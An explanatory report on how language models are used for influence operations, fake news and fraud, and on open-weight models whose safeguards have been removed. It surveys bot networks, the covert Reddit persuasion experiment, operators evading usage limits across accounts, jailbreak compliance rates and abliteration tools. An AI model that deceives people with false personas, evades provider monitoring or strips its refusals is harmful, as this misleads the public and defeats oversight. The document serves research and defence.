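Researchers disagree about what these results mean outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from the contest with the debaters that AI will make skilled advocacy abundant. They warn that this could help people who spread disinformation or run scams, who until now have had to find human workers. Velez and colleagues reply that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into the kind of conversation that persuades. But they accept that chatbots are highly persuasive once a conversation begins, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reach may matter more than skill.

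The covert experiment is better evidence of what a chatbot company could do than of what a lone user could do, because few individuals control an assistant that thousands of people use every day. But a lone user doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, and can have a model start an argument with anyone who will reply.

That user gains a lot of persuasive skill. The AI's effect of about 13 points was 2.7 times that of an ordinary crowd worker but only about 1.6 times that of an elite debater, so the least skilled people gain the most. The contest compared the AI alone with people writing without AI help, so these ratios apply to a user who hands the whole conversation to the AI. Long, instant replies might reveal the AI in an ordinary chat, but even at human length and speed it was about twice as persuasive as the crowd workers.

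Refusals also don't prevent people from using the models for ordinary political argument. The commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 followed their instructions in all but one conversation.

Most of that gain disappears if few people respond. At the response rate of the $1 offer, an advert seen by 10,000 people would lead to about 88 real conversations. If each conversation had the full 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, about 18 more people would take the user's side, and fewer would still do so a few months later. Bot networks try to avoid this problem by posting where people are already reading.

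Reaching an audience is much less of an obstacle for someone who already has one, such as the administrator of a large chat group, or who needs to influence only one person. The experiments are least informative about influencing one person, because they measured average shifts among thousands of strangers, usually after a single conversation. None tested weeks of private messages to somebody lonely, frightened or already angry.

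## Misinformation bots: one person running many false voices

A bot network is a group of automated accounts that one operator controls. Long before language models, simple programs could post messages on a schedule but couldn't write them, so the operator needed writers who knew the readers' language and could make each account sound like a different person. Someone also had to follow the discussions and reply while people were still reading them.

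Governments and companies hired staff to run networks of false accounts. A person working alone usually had to make every account repeat the same few slogans, which made the network easy to find. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) notes that platforms can recognise such networks by their duplicated text and regular posting times.

A language model can write the posts, vary the style from account to account and reply at any hour. It also lowers the language barrier, though more for some languages than others. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that models do worse in many African languages than in English, and that grammatically correct posts can still miss the nuances of local politics. But the shortage of text that limits the models in those languages also weakens the software that detects fake accounts, so their speakers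 are not necessarily safer.

A model can't provide followers, a reputation, or accounts that the platform will leave open. In most public cases since 2022, the operator produced plenty of text but struggled to find readers.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher showed how much text one person could post on a forum. He further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on old posts from a politics board on 4chan, an anonymous website where racist abuse is common. He called the result GPT-4chan. The project took roughly three months, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

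Kilcher's bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day, according to The Next Web. After a second run, the total passed 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Fortune (2022) reported that many readers thought a human was writing the posts. Others became suspicious because somebody who seemed to be in the Seychelles was posting all over the board at a rate no person could sustain. Most of them did not realise that nine more bots were posting at the same time.

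The board was an easy place to run a bot because users post anonymously, so Kilcher didn't have to invent personas, and nobody there expected polite or coherent arguments. Kilcher himself pointed out that most websites require a login, which would have defeated his method, and that even 4chan eventually blocked him. He called the project a prank and challenged his critics to name one concrete harm. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, answered that no research ethics board would have approved it, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning it.

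Kilcher also published the model. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the hosting site withdrew it, and by then others had posted copies elsewhere. Anyone who wanted a similar bot could skip most of the three months of work.

### The network on X

Two years later, a much larger network was operating on X, where every account needs a login, a name and a profile. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 accounts that had written more than 130,000 posts since January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives, and many had pictures of families, soldiers or Christian symbols. They supported Donald Trump for president and attacked four Democratic senators.

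The operator first used an OpenAI model, then switched in June 2024 to an open-weight model that its maker had tuned to refuse as little as possible. Linvill and Warren could tell because the bots sometimes mistakenly posted the model's remarks about itself or pieces of its instructions. The network's output rose sharply that month, but the new model may not have been the reason, because the first presidential debate was approaching.

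Few people responded to the posts, which by mid-September had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost for every 53 posts. The average account had 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. The operator partly made up for this by posting only replies to real users, because people who read a politician's post often see the replies underneath. A typical reply got a few dozen views. If the average was 40, the whole network had about 5 million views, but in most of these the viewer probably just glanced at a single sentence.

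The posts contained mostly opinions and few outright falsehoods, but they gave the false impression that hundreds of citizens held those opinions. Linvill and Warren compare the effect to signs in front gardens at election time. The network also backed a candidate in each of two Republican primaries, with more than 1,200 posts on one race and 2,800 on the other, and both candidates lost. Linvill told Axios, in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

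It isn't known how many people ran the network. Linvill and Warren thought it "highly unlikely" that a lone enthusiast was behind it, given the number of accounts, their careful design and the technical skill involved. They suspected a domestic political campaign. But DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes another network from the same autumn, which a researcher wrote "could also easily be the work of just one person". That network also drew little genuine engagement. When software writes the posts, their volume no longer shows how many people are behind them, and agents have made volume an even weaker clue since 2024.

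### The experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Anyone whose view changes awards a "delta" to the comment that changed it.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used their accounts to answer 1,061 posts with AI-written comments, without telling the users or the moderators. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports results for the 478 posts that had not since been deleted.

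| Who or what wrote the comment | Share of comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas before | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The personal details made almost no difference in this experiment, while Bengio and colleagues describe the wider evidence on personalisation as mixed. Part of the large gap between AI and humans comes from how they were compared. The human figure covers every direct reply, including hurried ones, while each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts and read by a researcher before it went online. Still, the personalised comments did better than about 99% of the individual users who commented often.

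The bots also lied about who they were. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, listed some of the false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An honest commenter can't invent experiences to suit an argument. The draft doesn't separate the effect of these inventions from the effect of good reasoning, so the results may be due as much to lying as to AI.

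According to the researchers, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. But when the moderators published the names of 13 accounts that were still active, they said Reddit had already removed others for breaking its terms of service. They didn't explain how Reddit had detected those accounts.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published, and Reddit said it was considering legal action.

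Of the cases in this section, the experiment is the best evidence that undisclosed bots can change minds outside a laboratory. But a research team ran the bots and checked every comment by hand, and the people they persuaded had asked to hear the other side, which doesn't happen in most political arguments online.

### One operator in Gaibandha

In the clearest case of a single operator, Anthropic found that someone in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, was using its Claude models to mass-produce false news in Bengali. The stories favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since an uprising in 2024. They accused rival parties, the interim government and student protest leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule.

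The operator wrote a program that requested material from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 picture descriptions, which the operator probably passed to another AI model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them up to a month ahead. The system needed little attention once it was running.

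The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand", and wrote elsewhere that "no one knows the news is fake". Video suited these viewers, but making it would once have required a writer, a narrator and an editor.

The 29 accounts in the Gaibandha case were Claude accounts, not false personas on social media. The operator switched between them to get around usage limits and avoid detection. One person was imitating a newsroom, unlike the network on X, where hundreds of accounts pretended to be voters.

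With AI, the operator alone produced as much as a small studio, but Anthropic found no evidence that the stories reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. It found videos that matched the operator's material on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but could not identify the channels that carried the full output. It also found no sign that the party had directed or paid for the work.

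### Seventy newsrooms and the Breakout Scale

A professional operation in the same report produced far more content but was no more successful. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of made-up journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

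The agency seems to have sold influence to whoever would pay, though Anthropic could not identify its customers. Its system rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers, and added a political slant to stories that had none. The network also published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically sided with the Congolese government, including in its conflict with Rwanda. The network was exposed when its sites published almost identical articles on the conflict within three minutes of each other.

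Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so the network might have drawn a larger response with more time.

Investigators rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. The scale shows how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Content in Category One stays within a single community on a single platform, and each higher category stands for wider exposure. Anthropic gave these ratings to three of its cases:

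| Operation | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | The network's own sites and its own accounts on X | Two |
| Gaibandha videos | Several channels on three video and social media platforms | Three |
| Pro-Russian stories in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

The lone operator scored higher than the agency, despite producing about 300 stories to the agency's 8,913, because the scale is based on where content spreads. It doesn't account for how much content there is, how many people see it or whether they believe it, so an operation can reach Category Three with a tiny audience. The Gaibandha rating is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't know who owned the channels on which the videos appeared. If the operator owned them all, the content had not really spread beyond its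 source.

In the third case, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for a radio station that people in the country already listened to. The other two operations had no such established audience. Across all nine influence cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media outlets distributed it.

### What a score of 80% means

Both the Gaibandha operator and the French agency used an ordinary commercial model. Other models may produce false news more or less readily, and *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) tested eight of them. The researchers work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia that NATO accredits but that doesn't speak for the alliance. They sent each model requests designed to get past its refusals and counted how often it produced text that broke the rules.

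Claude 4 Sonnet produced forbidden texts in response to 5.75% of the misinformation requests, and GPT-5 did so for 17%. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed had the highest rate, at 80%. That figure could easily be misread as a success rate for propaganda. No readers took part in the test, so it didn't measure whether anyone would have believed the texts or even noticed them.

Three unaltered models scored between 60% and 75%, compared with 80% for the safety-stripped model, so a propagandist in 2025 could get most of the same material without a stripped model. Removing safeguards seems to matter more for the other kinds of harmful content in the test, such as help with planning crimes, where the stripped model scored 74.5% and the most compliant unaltered one 30.5%. But Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't report how the stripped model behaved before someone altered it, so the test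 can't isolate the effect of the alteration. Developers have since replaced most of the tested models.

They also describe a seven-day campaign in which AI personas spread false claims about heart medicine and reached more than 85,000 people. They don't make clear whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation, so it is not good evidence that such a campaign would find an audience. They conclude that defences are too weak and that Western governments should build similar systems to use against their adversaries.

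### From bots to swarms

The operators in Gaibandha and France decided what their systems would do. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of networks that would make more of these decisions themselves. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

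Their main worry is false consensus. People judge what to believe partly by what others seem to believe, and this is often sensible. If 200 strangers have each tried a restaurant and 180 recommend it, their agreement is good evidence. If one person wrote all 180 recommendations, they are no better evidence than a single recommendation. A swarm could fake this kind of agreement about a politician or a vaccine. It could even make a view appear to have support from both sides by placing its voices in rival political communities.

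Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize" and try to separate forecasts from observations. The observations include faked recordings in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites with hundreds of domains but few human visitors. The network's articles seem to be meant for the programs that collect training data for AI models. The researchers forecast that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations of a message, and slowly change how a community talks.

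By October 2026, there was still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, whose first author also led the *Science* article. They divide AI-assisted influence into four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate their messages.
2. People direct a set of accounts with distinct personas.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets in response to the audience, with less supervision.
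4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work among themselves.

The Gaibandha operation fits the first level, although it ran with little supervision. The networks on X and in France reach the second level at most. The bots on X tailored each reply to the post above it but never wrote back when a real person answered them.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. Local people would supply genuine accounts, cultural knowledge and the trust of their neighbours, and AI would supply the volume. This would suit an organisation or a well-connected individual better than someone without local helpers.

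Anthropic found that a technology company in Istanbul had built a system to run about 1,000 fake accounts on X and was selling access to it for use in Malaysian politics. One request was for a million fake views on the prime minister's account. The company's dashboards showed millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not confirm the numbers and rated the operation Category Two.

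### The case for doubting the threat

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that misinformation had always been limited mainly by demand and distribution, not production. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, and a person with time for ten articles a day will not read twenty because a machine has written more of them. On this view, a lone operator with a language model is adding to a supply of false stories that most people ignore.

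Later evidence mostly supports this argument. Bengio and colleagues found little sign that people widely share the content of AI-powered influence operations. They also report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure is probably too low, because people have to recognise AI-generated text before they can classify it, and the users in the Zurich experiment didn't recognise it.

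Human propagandists faced the same obstacle. During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, paid staff to run a large Twitter operation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to show the limits of human labour, which AI can remove. But the findings could equally support the sceptics, because the agency had plenty of writers and still reached mainly a small group of users.

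The published cases are biased in the sceptics' favour, however. An AI company sees an operation while its operator is still preparing the material, and often closes the accounts before the campaign can spread. An operation that reached a large audience without anyone noticing its use of AI would not appear in the published cases.

### Harm without a mass audience

Even if the sceptics are right about mass persuasion, some kinds of harm need very few readers, and harassment needs only the victim. If a local journalist wakes up to 500 abusive messages from what appear to be 500 neighbours, the messages can do harm even if nobody else sees them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear that a swarm could adapt its abuse to the victim's replies, and that the victim may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the crowd is fake. They present this as a forecast and cite no case of it.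 But Anthropic has found a related kind of deception, in which an operation cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. To succeed, it had to deceive only a handful of people, who could be in danger if the wrong person learned what they had written.

A small audience can also be influential. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues argue that the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who shape opinion offline. If these people mistake a crowd of bots for public opinion, they may repeat its claims on the radio or in a sermon, where listeners can't check who first made them. This is plausible, but the researchers don't document a case of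 it happening.

False consensus may also need fewer readers than mass persuasion does. It works only if the same person sees several of the false voices, which is more likely in a small group than on a large platform. Kilcher's bots wrote a tenth of the posts on a busy board in a day, and a dozen accounts could easily be the majority in a village Facebook group. On X, 130,000 replies were scattered across the threads of politicians and sports teams, and many readers may have seen only one. Linvill and Warren counted views, likes and reposts, which don't measure whether readers were misled about what other voters thought.

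## Open-weight models with their safeguards removed

The operator of the bot network on X turned to an open-weight model with few refusals. Thousands of such models are now free to download, so a person with harmful goals no longer has to get past a company's refusals. How much that person gains depends on what the models can do, what hardware they need and how much of an obstacle those refusals were.

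### Why refusals don't last

A language model's parameters hold both its abilities and its refusals. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, from which it learns facts, languages and styles of writing. Later they train it to decline certain requests. This leaves most of the earlier learning in place, so a model that declines to write a fraudulent letter still has the ability to write one.

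A company that hosts a model can also filter requests and answers, but someone who downloads the model can run it without those filters. The model's refusals come with the download, but anyone who has the parameters can change them, and the developer can neither see nor undo the change. Tse and colleagues add that people sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it for a harmless purpose.

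In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the safeguards from 21 fairly small open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened, and succeeded with all 21. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They got every model to score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

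The condition that altered models keep their ability matters because a model that agrees to everything may give poor answers. When the researchers dropped this condition, some altered models scored as very harmful but had probably lost too much ability to be of practical use.

Altering a model to remove its safeguards once required an expert. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), software now automates the process, which can take only a few minutes.

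### How many there are and how often they comply

Most people who publish models use Hugging Face, a website that hosts them for free. NPR reported in May 2026 that the site listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Three other counts used different definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched for words that suggest weakened safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models had been built from which others, and so found many that weren't advertised as having weakened safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted models with any of three common labels.

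| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories whose descriptions suggest weakened safeguards |
| NPR, May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one method |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels |

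The counts in the table use different definitions, so they aren't evidence of a decline. Only NPR's two figures indicate a trend, but they cover a single method, so part of the tenfold rise may come from people switching to it from older methods. All the counts overstate the variety of models available, since many entries are compressed or duplicated versions of the same few models.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of the altered models with unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation, help with crimes and ways around regulations. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, while unaltered open-weight models still complied with 19.2%. The safety-stripped model in the NATO centre's test also had an 80% compliance rate on misinformation, but the two tests used different requests, so the match is probably a coincidence.

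Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models with 70 billion, though smaller models are usually less capable. Tse and colleagues cite research which found that the gap in dangerous abilities between the intact and stripped versions widens as models grow. This is because larger models have more dangerous abilities for refusals to block.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites earlier studies that found that removing a model's safeguards caused no substantial loss of general ability on standard tests. Hossain and colleagues' results agree, at least for carefully done alterations. Hobbyists made many of the thousands of published models, and nobody has tested most of them.

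### What downloads don't show

Twenty-five of the models that Lin and colleagues found had more than a million downloads each, and one had over 19 million. That one is a general-purpose model that its maker published without safeguards and that many developers have used as a starting point for their own models. Few of its downloads can have had anything to do with crime.

Download figures are a poor measure of use for other reasons too. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository, not for each person, so someone who downloads a model to a newly rented computer every day may add to the total each time. The site hides the figures for some repositories, and it can't count copies that people get elsewhere. A single download may serve thousands of people if the person who made it offers the model through a public website. The figures also don't show what people did with the model.

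Lin and colleagues tried to measure use more directly by examining 188 web applications listed in directories of AI tools. They found that 52 ran on models without safeguards. These offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. Some of the sexual material involved children. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to such models. That is a small number compared with 11,598 models, but one listing can reach many readers, and people who use a model privately have no reason to advertise it. Experienced forum members also coached newcomers in setting up free alternatives to paid criminal chatbots.

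Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. NPR describes X users who made pornography with altered models, a forum member who wanted to use AI for scam calls, and someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Nobody seems to have confirmed the last claim. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, was more worried about the models' tone than about the information they provide. Some altered models respond to a plan for violence with cheerful praise, and he fears the effect on a person who has nobody else to talk to. A refusal at least interrupts such a conversation. It is not known how often the praise makes a difference.

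### Criminal chatbots

Someone who can't set up a model can try to buy access to one. WormGPT, which its seller advertised as a custom chatbot for crime, appeared in June 2023 at prices from $70 to $5,600. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* (2025) explains that WormGPT was a version of GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, further trained on malicious code and fraudulent emails. Two months later, a journalist identified the seller as a 23-year-old Portuguese man, who closed the service and left his customers with nothing.

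Others soon copied the idea under names such as FraudGPT. Some sellers had no model of their own and relied mainly on a sinister name. Their software reworded customers' requests and passed them to an ordinary chatbot.

Xanthorox, a chatbot that attracted attention in 2025, shows that advertising for such tools can go well beyond the evidence. Some security blogs called it the first AI built entirely for crime, but nobody Scientific American interviewed could confirm that. Its creator admitted having hardware trouble and using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A promotional recording showed the chatbot answering a question about nuclear weapons with information that has been in textbooks for decades. The creator had sold at least 13 subscriptions, first at $200 a month and then at $300. Thirteen customers paying the higher price would bring in a modest $3,900 a month.

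Daniel Kelley, the security researcher who first wrote about the product, thought it was more effective than WormGPT. But Yael Kishon of KELA, a company that monitors criminal forums, had seen no discussion of it there and doubted that it was very active. Neither had results from an independent test.

Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos points out that scammers often cheat would-be scammers, especially inexperienced ones. A novice who buys a criminal chatbot therefore runs much the same risks as one who hires a criminal helper. The seller may take the money and vanish, or be arrested with a list of customers. The free models are a better choice for anyone able to run them, which may be why forum members teach each other to do so.

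### Servers that strangers can use

A person without a suitable computer might also use someone else's. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran a popular program for open-weight models and that outsiders could reach over the internet, based on 293 days of scanning. The program normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners had changed that.

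Far fewer of these computers are useful. The scans picked up 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. About 5,000 were both capable and reliably available.

Most of these computers ran compressed versions of well-known models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. At least 201, or about one in 870, had explicit instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards, though the researchers could see such instructions on only some of the machines. The others presumably ran models with their refusals intact but without a company monitoring what users asked.

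An outsider can use one of these machines without paying or having an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. If the machine is in a private home, the traffic also appears to come from an ordinary household. The Reuters story on the research, carried by Carrier Management (2026), lists spam, phishing and disinformation among the possible uses. However, the survey measured how many computers were open to abuse, not how many criminals had abused them. A criminal who uses one also has to trust a stranger's machine with the details of a crime.

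### Why many criminals still prefer Claude and ChatGPT

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models. He said this was because open-weight models take considerable technical expertise and computing power to run. This suggests that refusals are not the main thing holding criminals back, since otherwise they should have moved to models without safeguards by now.

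This is one analyst's judgement, and it may partly reflect what investigators can see, because a model on a home computer leaves no record with a provider. Still, his explanation is plausible, since hosted models are better, need no setup, and often have refusals that a determined person can get around. Axios also reports that the preference for hosted models is weakening because open-weight models are catching up, underground markets sell altered models and AI-powered hacking services, and hackers have grown more used to working with AI.

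The best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones come from hacking tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a company network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a better guide to how the models compare than to how they would do against a real company.

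AISI's testers report that the safeguards of the open-weight models hardly hindered them, so they didn't need a model with its safeguards removed. According to The Decoder's report on a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, got further than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't block the work either. Removing the refusals from some leading open-weight models may therefore add very little for hacking, because those models already refuse so little.

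Open-weight models' lag of a few months behind hosted ones makes no difference to someone who wants a convincing begging letter, because last year's models already write well enough. It matters much more to someone looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, because defenders with the newest hosted models may have already fixed them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and it seems to be getting shorter.

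### What fits on a home computer

The lag of four to seven months applies to the largest open-weight models, but an ordinary home computer can't run those, so people at home use smaller ones. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a score that takes 200 billion parameters now would take 20 billion a year from now. A home user would then be about a year behind the largest open-weight models and perhaps a year and a half behind the best hosted ones. These estimates are very rough, because the trend may not continue and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests.

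Puri, a researcher at RAND, also worked out how much computing power certain harmful campaigns would need. He broke past cases, such as a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a costly business email fraud, into the text, images and audio they required, then measured what a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to produce them. Consumer hardware would have been enough for nearly all the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would have been enough for any one of them.

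The calculation assumes that a small model's output is good enough to do the job, which Puri accepts isn't fully proven. It also leaves out accounts, audiences and ways of collecting money. But it suggests that computing power is no longer much of a barrier to producing deceptive material. Governments can't easily restore that barrier by limiting computing power, because the ordinary business and research tasks Puri examined need more of it than the harmful campaigns do. A limit low enough to stop a fraudster would also block legitimate work at hospitals and universities.

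People can also rent a large stripped model. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on a major service that sells access to models. At the end of August 2026, an American start-up began selling access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released that month. According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), the company markets it for security testing and blocks text about self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. Critics objected that an American company was selling dangerous abilities without any oversight. The American government's voluntary scheme for safety checks before release doesn't cover open-weight models.

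Users of such a service don't need their own hardware, but the provider can keep records, close accounts and answer police requests. Careful criminals will therefore find it less attractive than running a model at home, though impatient ones will prefer the convenience.

A model with its safeguards removed mainly offers a lone individual privacy and freedom from account closures. It adds less new ability, since the same person could often get similar or better help from a hosted model by accepting some risk of discovery. The gain is largest for someone who fears getting caught, has a decent computer, and wants something a middling model does well, such as writing large amounts of abuse, false news or fraudulent messages.

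### Safeguards that survive alteration

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in place even when someone retrains the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated this kind of retraining while training the model, so that it learned to keep its safeguards. They tested the method against 26 attempts to restore dangerous knowledge in biology, and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. It held up much better than earlier methods, which most of the attempts defeated. But some kinds of retraining that the researchers hadn't simulated still defeated it, and they concluded that its performance depended on which attacks were simulated during training.

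That method was among five defences that Hossain and colleagues later tested on already hardened models, and all five failed. They also cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the parameters. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last for several hundred steps. Designers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to those.

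A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology with possible uses in weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of words to flag suspect documents, and in one version a second program checked the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. The word list alone removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

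The filtered models did worse on a test of biological knowledge related to weapons and no worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Filtering is harder to undo than refusals because the attacker has to supply the missing material and teach it to the model, rather than restore abilities it already has.

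Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them, as a search tool might. The test questions were only a proxy for real weapons knowledge, and the models were small. Tse and colleagues add that nobody yet knows exactly which texts produce which abilities, so developers can't be sure what to leave out.

Filtering also works far better against some harms than others. It can work for biological weapons because the relevant knowledge is specialised and most users will never need it. A model that has never learned to write a persuasive letter or a news story would be useless to nearly everyone, so filtering can't do much about scams and propaganda. Hacking falls in between, since a programmer who fixes security flaws needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

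### Testing, staged release and hosting

Because users may be able to remove a model's safeguards, its developer has to consider what it could do without them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers remove the safeguards from their own models and retrain them before release, then compare the results with what is already available. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 when they adapted an open-weight model for misuse in biology and hacking to estimate how much risk its release would add. This kind of test gives a better idea of the worst case than questioning the model with its safeguards intact. It can still miss something, because attackers have years to try changes the developer didn't think of.

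A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start, but within weeks of the release the American start-up was selling a version without safeguards. Staged release affects when people get a model but doesn't limit what they can do to it afterwards.

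Hosting platforms can make altered models harder to find. Lin and colleagues report that such models break Hugging Face's content policy, but that the site acted only when users complained. Stokel-Walker reports that in late 2026 the site removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but left thousands of other altered models up. The site could probably reach most of the traffic with little effort by acting against a small number of accounts, because *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the top 5% of publishers of altered models account for over 60% of downloads.

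Removing the models from Hugging Face wouldn't get rid of them, though. Lin and colleagues found that a third of those on the site had already spread to at least one of five other platforms. Licences that forbid harmful uses don't help much either. At least a quarter of the models behind the web applications in the same study were used in ways that broke their licences, and Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy. Removal would mostly affect casual users, who may not know where else to look. They include many of the novices these models might help, so removal could be worthwhile even though a determined person would get around it.

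### The dispute over open release

Some defenders of unrestricted models point to legitimate work that refusals obstruct, such as security research or police exercises that simulate a terrorist attack. Others object to the power of a few companies. The developer of one program that removes refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. He compares an AI model to a search engine and considers criminal use unavoidable because the model is a tool.

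Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's inner workings, which access through a provider doesn't allow. A clinic can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model to their language when no large firm would do it for them. The provider can't change or withdraw a model that people already have on their own machines. AISI warns about open-weight models but also relies on them for some of its safety research.

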